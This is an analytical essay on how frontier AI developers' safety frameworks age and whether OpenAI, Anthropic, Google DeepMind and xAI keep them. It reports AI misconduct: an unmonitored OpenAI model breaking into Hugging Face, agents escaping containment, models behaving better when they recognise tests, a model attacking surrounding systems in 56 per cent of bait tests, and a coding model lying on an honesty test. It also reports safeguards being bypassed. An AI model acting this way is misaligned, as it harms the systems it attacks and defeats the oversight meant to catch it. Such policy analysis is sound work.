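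Size, if it matters at all, seems to have the opposite effect to newness. Hamann and colleagues found that larger firms benefit more from planning. A large company can afford specialists to do the analysis, and it has more teams to coordinate. Miller and Cardinal, however, found no large effect of size. Capon and colleagues found none among their manufacturers, but all of those were among the 500 largest industrial companies in the United States, so their result is weak evidence about how large firms differ from small ones.

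### What does this suggest about AI developers?

The largest AI developers combine characteristics that these studies usually find in different companies. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, are young and have grown very quickly, but any developer large enough to need a framework under California's law can afford plenty of planners. Google is a huge company founded in 1998, but its AI business is changing as fast as any other developer's.

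The evidence on size suggests that such companies could benefit from planning at least as much as the average firm, but the evidence on newness suggests that the younger ones might benefit less. These results shouldn't be combined into an estimate, because Brinckmann and colleagues studied small firms, whose difficulties may disappear once a firm has thousands of employees and several billion dollars. A company that rich could pay for analysis, but it might still lack experience, because it has no past catastrophes to draw on when deciding where its capability thresholds should be.

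The effect of frequent reorganisation is even harder to assess, because none of the meta-analyses tested it. Reorganisation could plausibly make formal planning more useful or less. For example, a framework might require the head of security to approve any internal deployment of a model with strong hacking ability. If the company then merges the security team into another department, the new managers could learn from the written rule that somebody has to take over the decision. But the rule could also lapse because nobody thinks it is their job to enforce it. This is a practical problem, as several people who led safety work at OpenAI have left.

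In the Australian survey, about half of the businesses that had a written plan in 1995 reported having no plan in at least one of the next three years, which gives a rough indication of how easily plans lapse. These were small firms, and no law required them to keep their plans. California's law should prevent a large developer from letting its framework lapse, but it can't guarantee that the people named in the framework still have the authority, staff and knowledge to carry it out.

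The results on profit also do not necessarily apply to safety. Fredrickson and Mitchell's companies may have suffered because thorough decisions took too long. A delay in releasing an AI model, however, may cost the developer money and still make the public safer. If the developer spends an extra month testing whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, it may lose some customers to a competitor, but its testers have more time to find a danger. The same delay would be harmful if a model were already attacking other companies' computers and the developer had to decide whether to shut it down. A framework for an unstable industry could therefore require unhurried testing before a release and still allow one person to stop a model immediately in an emergency.

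George and colleagues found that planning was most strongly related to effectiveness, which they define as whether an organisation achieves its goals, and most weakly related to efficiency. The result on effectiveness is the most relevant to frontier AI frameworks, which are also meant to achieve particular goals. If a developer wants to prevent the theft of its model weights enough to accept the trade-offs, a plan might help it do so for the same reasons that plans help companies reach other goals. But a legal mandate puts outside pressure on developers, and George and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes adopt planning to look legitimate, including under such pressure, which could make the planning less effective.

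The research gives no good reason to exempt AI developers from planning duties just because they or their industry are unstable. But it is not enough to estimate how much a mandate would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The average relationship between planning and performance is small, and probably exists partly because success leads companies to plan. Most of the companies studied could also choose whether to plan. For developers whose models improve every few months, the evidence about revising plans is more useful. California requires only an annual review, which is a long interval when models change that quickly.

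## How well does a written plan hold up when the technology changes quickly?

A framework's wording stays the same between annual reviews, but the framework may protect people less well as the models improve.

### How a plan loses its value

A plan's list of hazards is often the first part to become incomplete. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework tracked cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomous models. By April 2025, the company was also studying "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Anthropic added a category for sabotage in February 2026, partly because a model with enough access could tamper with the training of its successors. That danger was remote in 2023, when models did little of the work of building other models.

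A threshold is useful only while some models fall below it. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach that level. By mid-November GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two newest models, had reached it too, according to the company's safety report, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Because the framework has no level above Critical, the next model will get the same rating even if it is far better at hacking than Astra, and OpenAI will have to decide without a threshold whether it needs stronger safeguards.

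Tests can stop being useful because models get too good at them. Once every new model breaks into a simulated network on all 20 of its attempts, the test can't show which is the most dangerous. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, according to the same safety report.

Safeguards designed for weaker models can become outdated. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Better monitoring tools would not have helped if nobody thought the model needed monitoring.

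These problems affect the text of a plan. The habit of planning may last longer, because it consists of things people do repeatedly, such as testing each model, asking what else could go wrong and changing the rules when the answer is worrying. If every model passes a test, a team with this habit will notice and build a harder one. But the habit depends on people with the time and authority to keep it up, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company still has them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before, which OpenAI disputed, saying the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Reading the Preparedness Framework would not have settled the matter, because its text would have been the same either way.

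### Hacking tests between April and December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the institute reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

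These results may overstate what the models could do to a real company. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The change over eight months is still large. A developer that reviewed its framework in March 2026 could have written a rule requiring extra security for any model that beat the small network, and the rule would have seemed cautious because no model had done so. By December, some models could beat a much harder network. Under California's annual review requirement, the developer would not have had to look at the rule again until March 2027.

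The annual review is only a minimum, but reviewing more often has drawbacks. Anthropic's original policy called for comprehensive tests every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months and disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. It had found that the shorter interval made its teams test often rather than thoroughly. A law could instead require a review after an important event, such as a model first passing the hardest test named in its developer's framework. A developer would then review sooner when models were improving quickly, and wouldn't have to repeat the review when little had changed. However, it would have a reason to name a very hard test in order to delay the review.

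### Planning in other fast-moving industries

Computer companies in the 1980s also had to make decisions before their information went out of date. In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989), the management researcher Kathleen Eisenhardt studied eight microcomputer makers. The fast management teams made major decisions within about four months, while the slow ones took at least six months and sometimes more than a year.

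In Eisenhardt's study, the teams that decided quickly used more information than the slow ones and compared more options, considering several at once instead of one after another. They followed current figures on their own operations, while slow teams relied more on forecasts. They also made each decision fit their other decisions and plans, and their companies tended to perform better. This complicates Fredrickson and Mitchell's finding that thorough decision-making went with poor results in the forest-products industry, because Eisenhardt's best teams were both thorough and quick. But Eisenhardt studied only eight companies, too few to establish a general rule, and success may make it easier to decide quickly.

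An AI developer's closest equivalent to those current figures would be test results from a model still in training and records of what the model does inside the company. A developer whose framework relies on a forecast of the next model's abilities can be unprepared if the forecast is wrong. OpenAI relied on such a forecast when it left its model unmonitored.

Oil companies planned years ahead until the price shocks of the 1970s made their forecasts unreliable. In *Strategic Planning in a Turbulent Environment* (2003), Robert Grant examined how eight of the world's largest oil companies had changed their planning since then. They still planned, but over shorter periods, with fewer planners, less formal documents and less reliance on single forecasts. Head offices gave business units demanding performance targets and let the units decide how to meet them. Grant called this "planned emergence"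 and found that it helped companies adapt and coordinate, but produced little innovation.

Grant's study describes what these companies did, so it can't show that they would have done worse with the old system. It does show that a large company can loosen its plans and keep its goals firm. An AI developer could do the same by dropping a detailed list of security controls while still promising that criminals will not be able to steal its models.

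### How much structure is best?

Too many rules can stop an organisation from adapting, while too few leave its staff to improvise everything. Jason Davis, Kathleen Eisenhardt and Christopher Bingham built a computer simulation of this trade-off in *Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules* (2009). It works roughly like this:

1. The simulation gives a firm a stream of business opportunities, each with a set of features.
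2. The firm has rules for dealing with them. Each rule fixes some of the firm's actions and leaves the rest to improvisation. The more actions the rules fix, the more structure the firm has.
3. The firm has a limited amount of attention, and improvising uses more of it than following a rule.
4. If enough of the firm's actions suit an opportunity, it captures the opportunity and earns a payoff.
5. The researchers repeat this with different amounts of structure and different kinds of market, then compare the firms' earnings.

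Firms with a moderate amount of structure did best. Having too little was worse than having too much, because a firm that improvised everything soon ran out of attention. As the market became less predictable, the best amount of structure fell and the range that worked well narrowed, so it was easier to get the amount wrong.

Unpredictability weakens detailed rules more than simple ones, and a calculation separate from the simulation illustrates why. Suppose a rule works only if every detail in it is right. If each detail has a 90 per cent chance of being right, a rule with two details works 81 per cent of the time and a rule with six works 53 per cent. If that chance is 50 per cent, the figures fall to 25 per cent and less than 2 per cent.

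For AI developers, this suggests a few simple rules that are likely to remain valid. A rule such as "Two people must approve any copying of a model's weights" should still make sense after several new generations of models. A rule that names a particular test, a pass mark and the tools the model may use could be out of date within months.

But the simulated firm loses only a payoff when its rules fail, whereas an AI developer's failure could hurt thousands of people, which is a reason to accept more structure than worked best in the simulation. Unlike the simulated firm, a developer that wants to release a model quickly also has a motive to choose loose rules, and it may call a rule inflexible when the real problem is that following it would be expensive.

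### Mintzberg's objection

Henry Mintzberg, a professor of management, thought planning had deeper problems than too much detail. In *The Rise and Fall of Strategic Planning* (1994), he argued that planners wrongly assume they can predict the future, or that the world will stay the same while they carry out their plan. He also objected to separating the people who plan from the people who do the work, and doubted that any formal procedure could replace the judgement and creativity that good strategy requires.

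His second objection applies to a framework written mainly by lawyers who seldom speak to the engineers training the models. His first is less damaging to frontier AI frameworks than to ordinary business plans. A developer can set a threshold for hacking ability without predicting when a model will reach it, but must assume that this ability will still be a good sign of danger.

Igor Ansoff, one of the founders of strategic planning, replied to an earlier version of Mintzberg's argument in 1991. Mintzberg favoured learning from experience, but Ansoff thought trial and error was too slow when conditions were changing quickly, so companies needed to think ahead. His reply is especially persuasive for catastrophic risks. A computer company can lose some money on a bad product and learn from it. An AI developer can also learn from small failures, but it can't responsibly wait for a model to help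 cause an epidemic before deciding how to prevent one.

### How developers have revised their frameworks

OpenAI made the first major revision to its framework in April 2025, 16 months after publishing it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk but would now consider releasing "high-risk" ones with suitable precautions. The change was smaller than this description suggests. The 2023 rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

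Other changes did loosen the framework. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of its tracked risks and instead handled it through its usage rules and other policies. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival. One change made the framework stricter: OpenAI added reports on whether its safeguards worked.

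In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and a preliminary finding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Much of the framework still dated from 2023, and the company's models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set that year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The rewrite still seems unfinished. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The company was still working on a framework for this. By 18 November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before public release, according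 to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These practices are stricter than a year earlier, but GPT-6.2's safety report, also from November, still used the old High and Critical levels.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. The 2024 revision replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was well short of each capability threshold, because Anthropic's best tests kept changing. It also dropped a requirement to keep a specific safety margin between a model's abilities and the next threshold, which Anthropic said nobody could yet measure reliably.

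Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 has no such general commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that the risks are contained. It also no longer commits to protecting model weights from theft by hostile states regardless of what its rivals do, and instead recommends this protection for the whole industry. In return, Anthropic began publishing a report on its overall risks every three to six months, and these reports cover some models that it uses only internally.

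Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. The third, in September 2025, covered a wider range of risks (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). It added harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework, so the companies disagreed about which risks to include. Version 3.1 followed in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls it an improvement overall but finds the new section on governance thin. The company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

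| Developer | Earlier commitment | Revised commitment | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Persuasion is a tracked risk | Other policies deal with persuasion | Looser |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No exception for rivals' conduct | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Looser, with conditions |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Reports on capabilities | Reports on safeguards as well | Stricter |
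| Anthropic, 2024 | Specified tests every three months | An argument that the model is well short of the threshold; full assessments up to six months apart | Vaguer and less frequent |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay only in certain competitive situations | Looser |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Lists of controls for more capable future models | A "strong argument" for safety, recommended to the whole industry | Vaguer and looser |
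| Anthropic, 2026 | Safety reports when new models launch | Regular reports on overall risk as well | Stricter |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Existing security levels | A higher security standard, Security Level 2+ | Stricter |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | No separate governance section | A short one that relies on internal judgement | Stricter but vague |

These revisions do not necessarily affect a company's legal duties. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a separate legal compliance document and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a compliance document in May, based on relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework. A developer can therefore weaken its voluntary policy while leaving its compliance document unchanged. The revisions are better evidence of how developers plan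 than of what the law has achieved.

### Learning, or escaping a commitment?

Frequent revision could mean that a developer is learning or that it is dropping inconvenient promises. Anthropic's 2024 changes to its testing look mostly like learning. The company had tried the original rules for a year, found specific faults in them and admitted that it had not fully followed them in several cases. Its move from testing every three months to every six could well improve safety if it replaces rushed tests with more thorough ones.

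The timing of some later changes is more suspicious. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic decided that its next security standard did not have to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from many users getting past a model's safeguards, and that a few employees capable of stealing the weights would add little to it. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just when the stricter rule would have become a burden.

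A similar thing happened with AI that does AI research. Once a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company's policy required it to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said it was becoming harder to be confident and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Under the July version, the threshold is met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of progress.

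Neither case proves that Anthropic was trying to escape its commitments. A company learns most about a threshold when its models get close to it, so honest corrections will often come just before a commitment takes effect. Anthropic had also begun writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which included some of what the detailed argument would have required. But it dropped the obligation to show, at the lower threshold, that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

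Anthropic's decision to end its general commitment to pause is harder to describe as learning. Its main reason was that the world could become more dangerous if it stopped while less careful rivals continued. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, and it had rivals in 2023 too. Its view of the competition may have changed, but it did not claim to have found that the models were less dangerous than it had thought.

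Williams and Freund give the best defence of the decision in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. They were initially critical, but came to think it was better to admit the limits of a commitment than to keep one the company would not follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy had an exception for when competitors lacked similar safeguards. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could force it to stop. Coglianese and Lazer's analysis predicts the same problem when regulators force firms to act on their own findings.

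Williams and Freund still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress. The company appears to be pursuing at least some of these goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

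Anthropic also slowed down without a written duty to do so. In November 2026 it delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks to work on safety and security, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. This is some evidence against the most cynical reading of the February revision. But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and outsiders have no rule for judging whether six weeks was enough.

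So far, OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework looks less like an attempt to avoid its own requirements, because the company applied the old threshold first. It paused work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements, then rated the model Critical. The new text will be better evidence of whether OpenAI has learned from experience, which it will have done if it replaces outdated tests but still requires strong safeguards for models like Astra. The rewrite will look much more like avoidance if it allows weaker safeguards for such models without good evidence that they are safer than OpenAI believed.

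The oil companies in Grant's study simplified their plans but kept their targets demanding. Anthropic has made its plans for future models more flexible and turned some of its targets into recommendations. If competition is the reason, a company acting alone may be unable to restore those targets. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds, adjust them as safety methods improve, and show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI suggests basing these thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would remain informative even for models that already pass tests on a simulated network. But it measures general ability, so developers would still need other tests to find out what a model could do to a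 company's computers or in a biology laboratory.

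## Do AI developers follow the plans they publish?

A capability threshold protects people only if the developer acts when a model reaches it. Many frameworks don't describe clearly what the developer will do at that point, so outsiders can't check whether it has done it.

### How much do the plans promise?

After the Seoul summit of 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, for instance as a number of deaths or a sum of economic damage. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it never mentions and 100 per cent on one it meets as well as possible. A firm promise scores higher than a statement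 that the company "may consider" something. The overall score is the average of the scores in four equally weighted areas.

| Developer | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
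| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that copied the best existing passage on every criterion. It would score three times the median, so most developers could improve their frameworks considerably using only existing material. They have the most to copy on governance, where other industries settled long ago how to organise audits and committees, and the least on risk analysis, probably because nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI.

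None of the twelve companies committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it hadn't already listed, and none scored above 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would tolerate. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Most gave themselves discretion over important steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

These scores measure each framework against an ideal taken from industries with decades of practice, so Anthropic's 34 per cent does not mean that its framework provides a third of the safety it should. The scores also depend on whether a framework describes a process, so a company could score well for having thresholds that it had set far too high. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it, but the boundary between a "partial" and a "moderate" answer is still a matter of judgement. The researchers work for SaferAI,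 which helped G42, the company that came third, to write its framework.

The rankings also depend on what the assessor counts. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind because its framework makes more explicit promises. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog that also looks at what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The scores are also partly out of date, because they cover a version of Anthropic's policy that it replaced in February 2026.

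A company can score well without keeping its promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer with careful practices and a thin document would look worse than one that ignored its detailed document. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the effectiveness of frameworks was still uncertain and that outsiders had done little to assess compliance. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks developers' safety promises and has made several of the allegations below. For now, the best evidence on compliance comes from individual cases.

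### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. But the model had passed the marks the company had set on all three of its hacking tests, so OpenAI couldn't rule it out and chose to be cautious.

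Under the Preparedness Framework, this rating brought two kinds of duty. One was to stop people misusing the model, and OpenAI supplied protections as it had promised. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, set up automatic monitors to watch for dangerous conversations, and asked people who often used the riskier functions to prove their identity. The UK AI Security Institute found a general method of getting past the protections in about ten hours, though the method could need many attempts at a single request.

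OpenAI and its critics disagree about the other duty, which concerned the model's own behaviour. The table of requirements for a High rating in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. (A misaligned model pursues something its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research.) *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping these safeguards and so breaking California's law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, because it believed the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, meaning that it could carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without a person directing it. The company conceded that the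 framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The neighbouring column of the same table describes the danger in terms of what a model could do "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If the safeguards exist to meet that danger, it is reasonable to think that a model without autonomy doesn't need them. But the column that states the requirement contains no such condition, and a reader would naturally look there to find out what OpenAI had promised. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the rule did not look ambiguous to him. The plain wording favours the critics, but OpenAI's reading is not absurd.

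OpenAI's evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy was weaker than its reading of the framework. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. Its safety report also describes tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which the model was still finding new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. These tests make it harder to be sure that the model lacked autonomy as the framework defines it, but they don't prove autonomy, because the testers may have been guiding the work.

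OpenAI therefore handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had High-level hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out, but it assumed that the model wasn't autonomous even though it couldn't properly measure this. The second assumption spared the company from a requirement it was not ready to meet. OpenAI reviewed what the model did in internal use only afterwards, and it wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. If the critics are right that the rule applied, OpenAI's own description implies that the company did not meet it.

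California's attorney general did not settle the matter at the time. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In November it sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Even a willing prosecutor might have found the February case difficult. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework, and in this case the developer was interpreting a disputed sentence that it had written itself.

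### Why did OpenAI pause work on Astra?

Six months later OpenAI applied the same framework much more strictly. The written threshold, the Hugging Face break-in and public pressure could each have caused the pause, so the order of events matters.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face. The company immediately stops some research work. |
| 25 July | Outside experts say publicly that the models involved may already be Critical. |
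| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that Astra, a different model, is Critical. It pauses work on Astra that falls short of new security controls. |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training, and says its largest planned training run is still on hold. |
| 28 August | The large run restarts. |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards good enough for release. |

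If a model is Critical in cybersecurity, the framework says OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra was Critical, which the rule did not clearly require, but it did not halt the model's development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing only those activities that did not yet meet its new controls. The rule requires a halt only until the company specifies a standard for safeguards, and OpenAI described its stricter controls in the same announcement, which may have met that condition. But the framework elsewhere requires adequate safeguards while a Critical model is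 still in development, so specifying them would not have been enough for long.

Part of the slowdown had nothing to do with the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that immediately after the break-in, the company stopped research runs in which its advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. This was weeks before the finding about Astra. OpenAI later said the two-week training pause also came after the incident. It also began to require stronger monitoring of training and tests for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High, below the Critical threshold.

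OpenAI treated the two models differently, which suggests that the threshold affected its decisions. For models at Sol's level, it required the new monitoring when they used tools in tests or in reinforcement learning. For Astra, from 7 August, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools for any purpose, and it stopped work that could not meet the strictest security standard. The models' different ratings can explain this more easily than the break-in or the bad publicity can, because both models belonged to the same company in the same month, after both events. However, OpenAI also applied the strictest security to its other hacking-related work, and a cautious company might guard its most dangerous model more closely without any written threshold.

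OpenAI also had good technical grounds for the rating. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It attacked a hardened operating system in a similar way, gaining full control from an ordinary user's account, OpenAI reported on 1 September. These are the kinds of ability that the threshold describes, so they were enough on their own to justify the rating.

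It is harder to judge how much public pressure contributed. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reports that several experts said in July that the models behind the break-in already seemed to meet the definition of Critical. OpenAI did not directly answer whether they did. One of the experts, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, acknowledged that the definition left room for dispute, because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) notes that the August announcement about Astra followed a Reuters report that more of OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. By then, OpenAI had good reason to show that it was taking its framework seriously, but this evidence rests on timing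 alone. There is no sign of a government order, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

The contrast with February gives some further support to the idea that the incident and the attention mattered. OpenAI interpreted an unclear rule in the least demanding way when few people were watching, but in August it acted on a mere possibility. This is weak evidence because the two cases involve different rules and a much more capable model.

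Most likely, the break-in caused the general slowdown, and the threshold determined that Astra would face the tightest restrictions and when they would start. OpenAI gave both reasons, and the Free Press Journal reported the company's position that its new measures were not solely a response to the break-in. Astra is therefore an example of a plan affecting a decision, though the break-in also contributed a great deal.

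The decision burdened OpenAI enough to suggest that the company wanted to do more than appear careful. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and said the security work had delayed its research. When it prepared Astra for release, it offered the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

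OpenAI also built a test that imitated the conditions of the July break-in, using bait to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when its assigned task was too hard. With its normal protections switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. In a separate test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful hacking requests that used tricks to get past its training, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. These results are useful early signs, but OpenAI designed the tests, and a model that recognises bait may leave it alone. They also don't show that the framework caused the improvement, which OpenAI attributes to several long-running research projects. OpenAI designed the first test in response to the break-in.

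### Who carries out OpenAI's plan?

The Astra decision came just after OpenAI reportedly broke up its preparedness team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility for biology, hacking and other dangers, and the company called this streamlining before a stock-market flotation. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and said the leaders for each area all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

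Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks, but they disagree on whether those people still form a team. The reorganisation does not seem to have violated the Preparedness Framework, which gives the main decisions to an internal Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and a committee of the board.

OpenAI's handling of Astra gives some reason to think that the work survived. Within about a week of the reported break-up, staff had tested the model and concluded that it might be Critical, and the company's leaders had acted on that finding. This is reassuring about the first few days but is little evidence about the following year, since an experienced group can finish an assessment it has already started. The arrangement could prove weaker for dangers that cross several areas, such as a model that uses its hacking skill to interfere with the training of its successor.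 The outcome would then depend heavily on whether Jain has the time and authority to bring the separate groups together. Stelling and colleagues found that only four of the twelve frameworks described an executive in charge of risk or a similar role, and OpenAI's was not among them.

### xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The clearest breach on record came before California's law took effect. In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually precise rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test, Gallagher reports. AI Lab Watch noticed, and its founder, Zach Stein-Perlman, accused xAI of trying to break its policy "quietly", according to The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025).

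xAI's defence was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. That is unconvincing. Programmers give such models access to their files and let them work with little supervision, so a dishonest one could do more damage than a dishonest chatbot. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. Perhaps xAI made the model more honest in order to comply, which would mean that the rule had worked. It might also have adjusted the model until it passed this particular test, or simply been lucky. One score can't distinguish between these explanations.

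xAI had already broken a vaguer promise. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and safety tests, although it had committed itself to sharing its results. The draft of its framework had also contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final version, a month later, left them out (Stelling and colleagues record both events).

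The Grok Code Fast 1 case also shows why counting known breaches is a poor way to judge which company behaves best. This breach was easy to verify because 71.9 is more than 50, but few vague promises can be checked so easily. Companies that make precise promises will therefore tend to have more provable failures than companies that make vague ones, even if they take more care.

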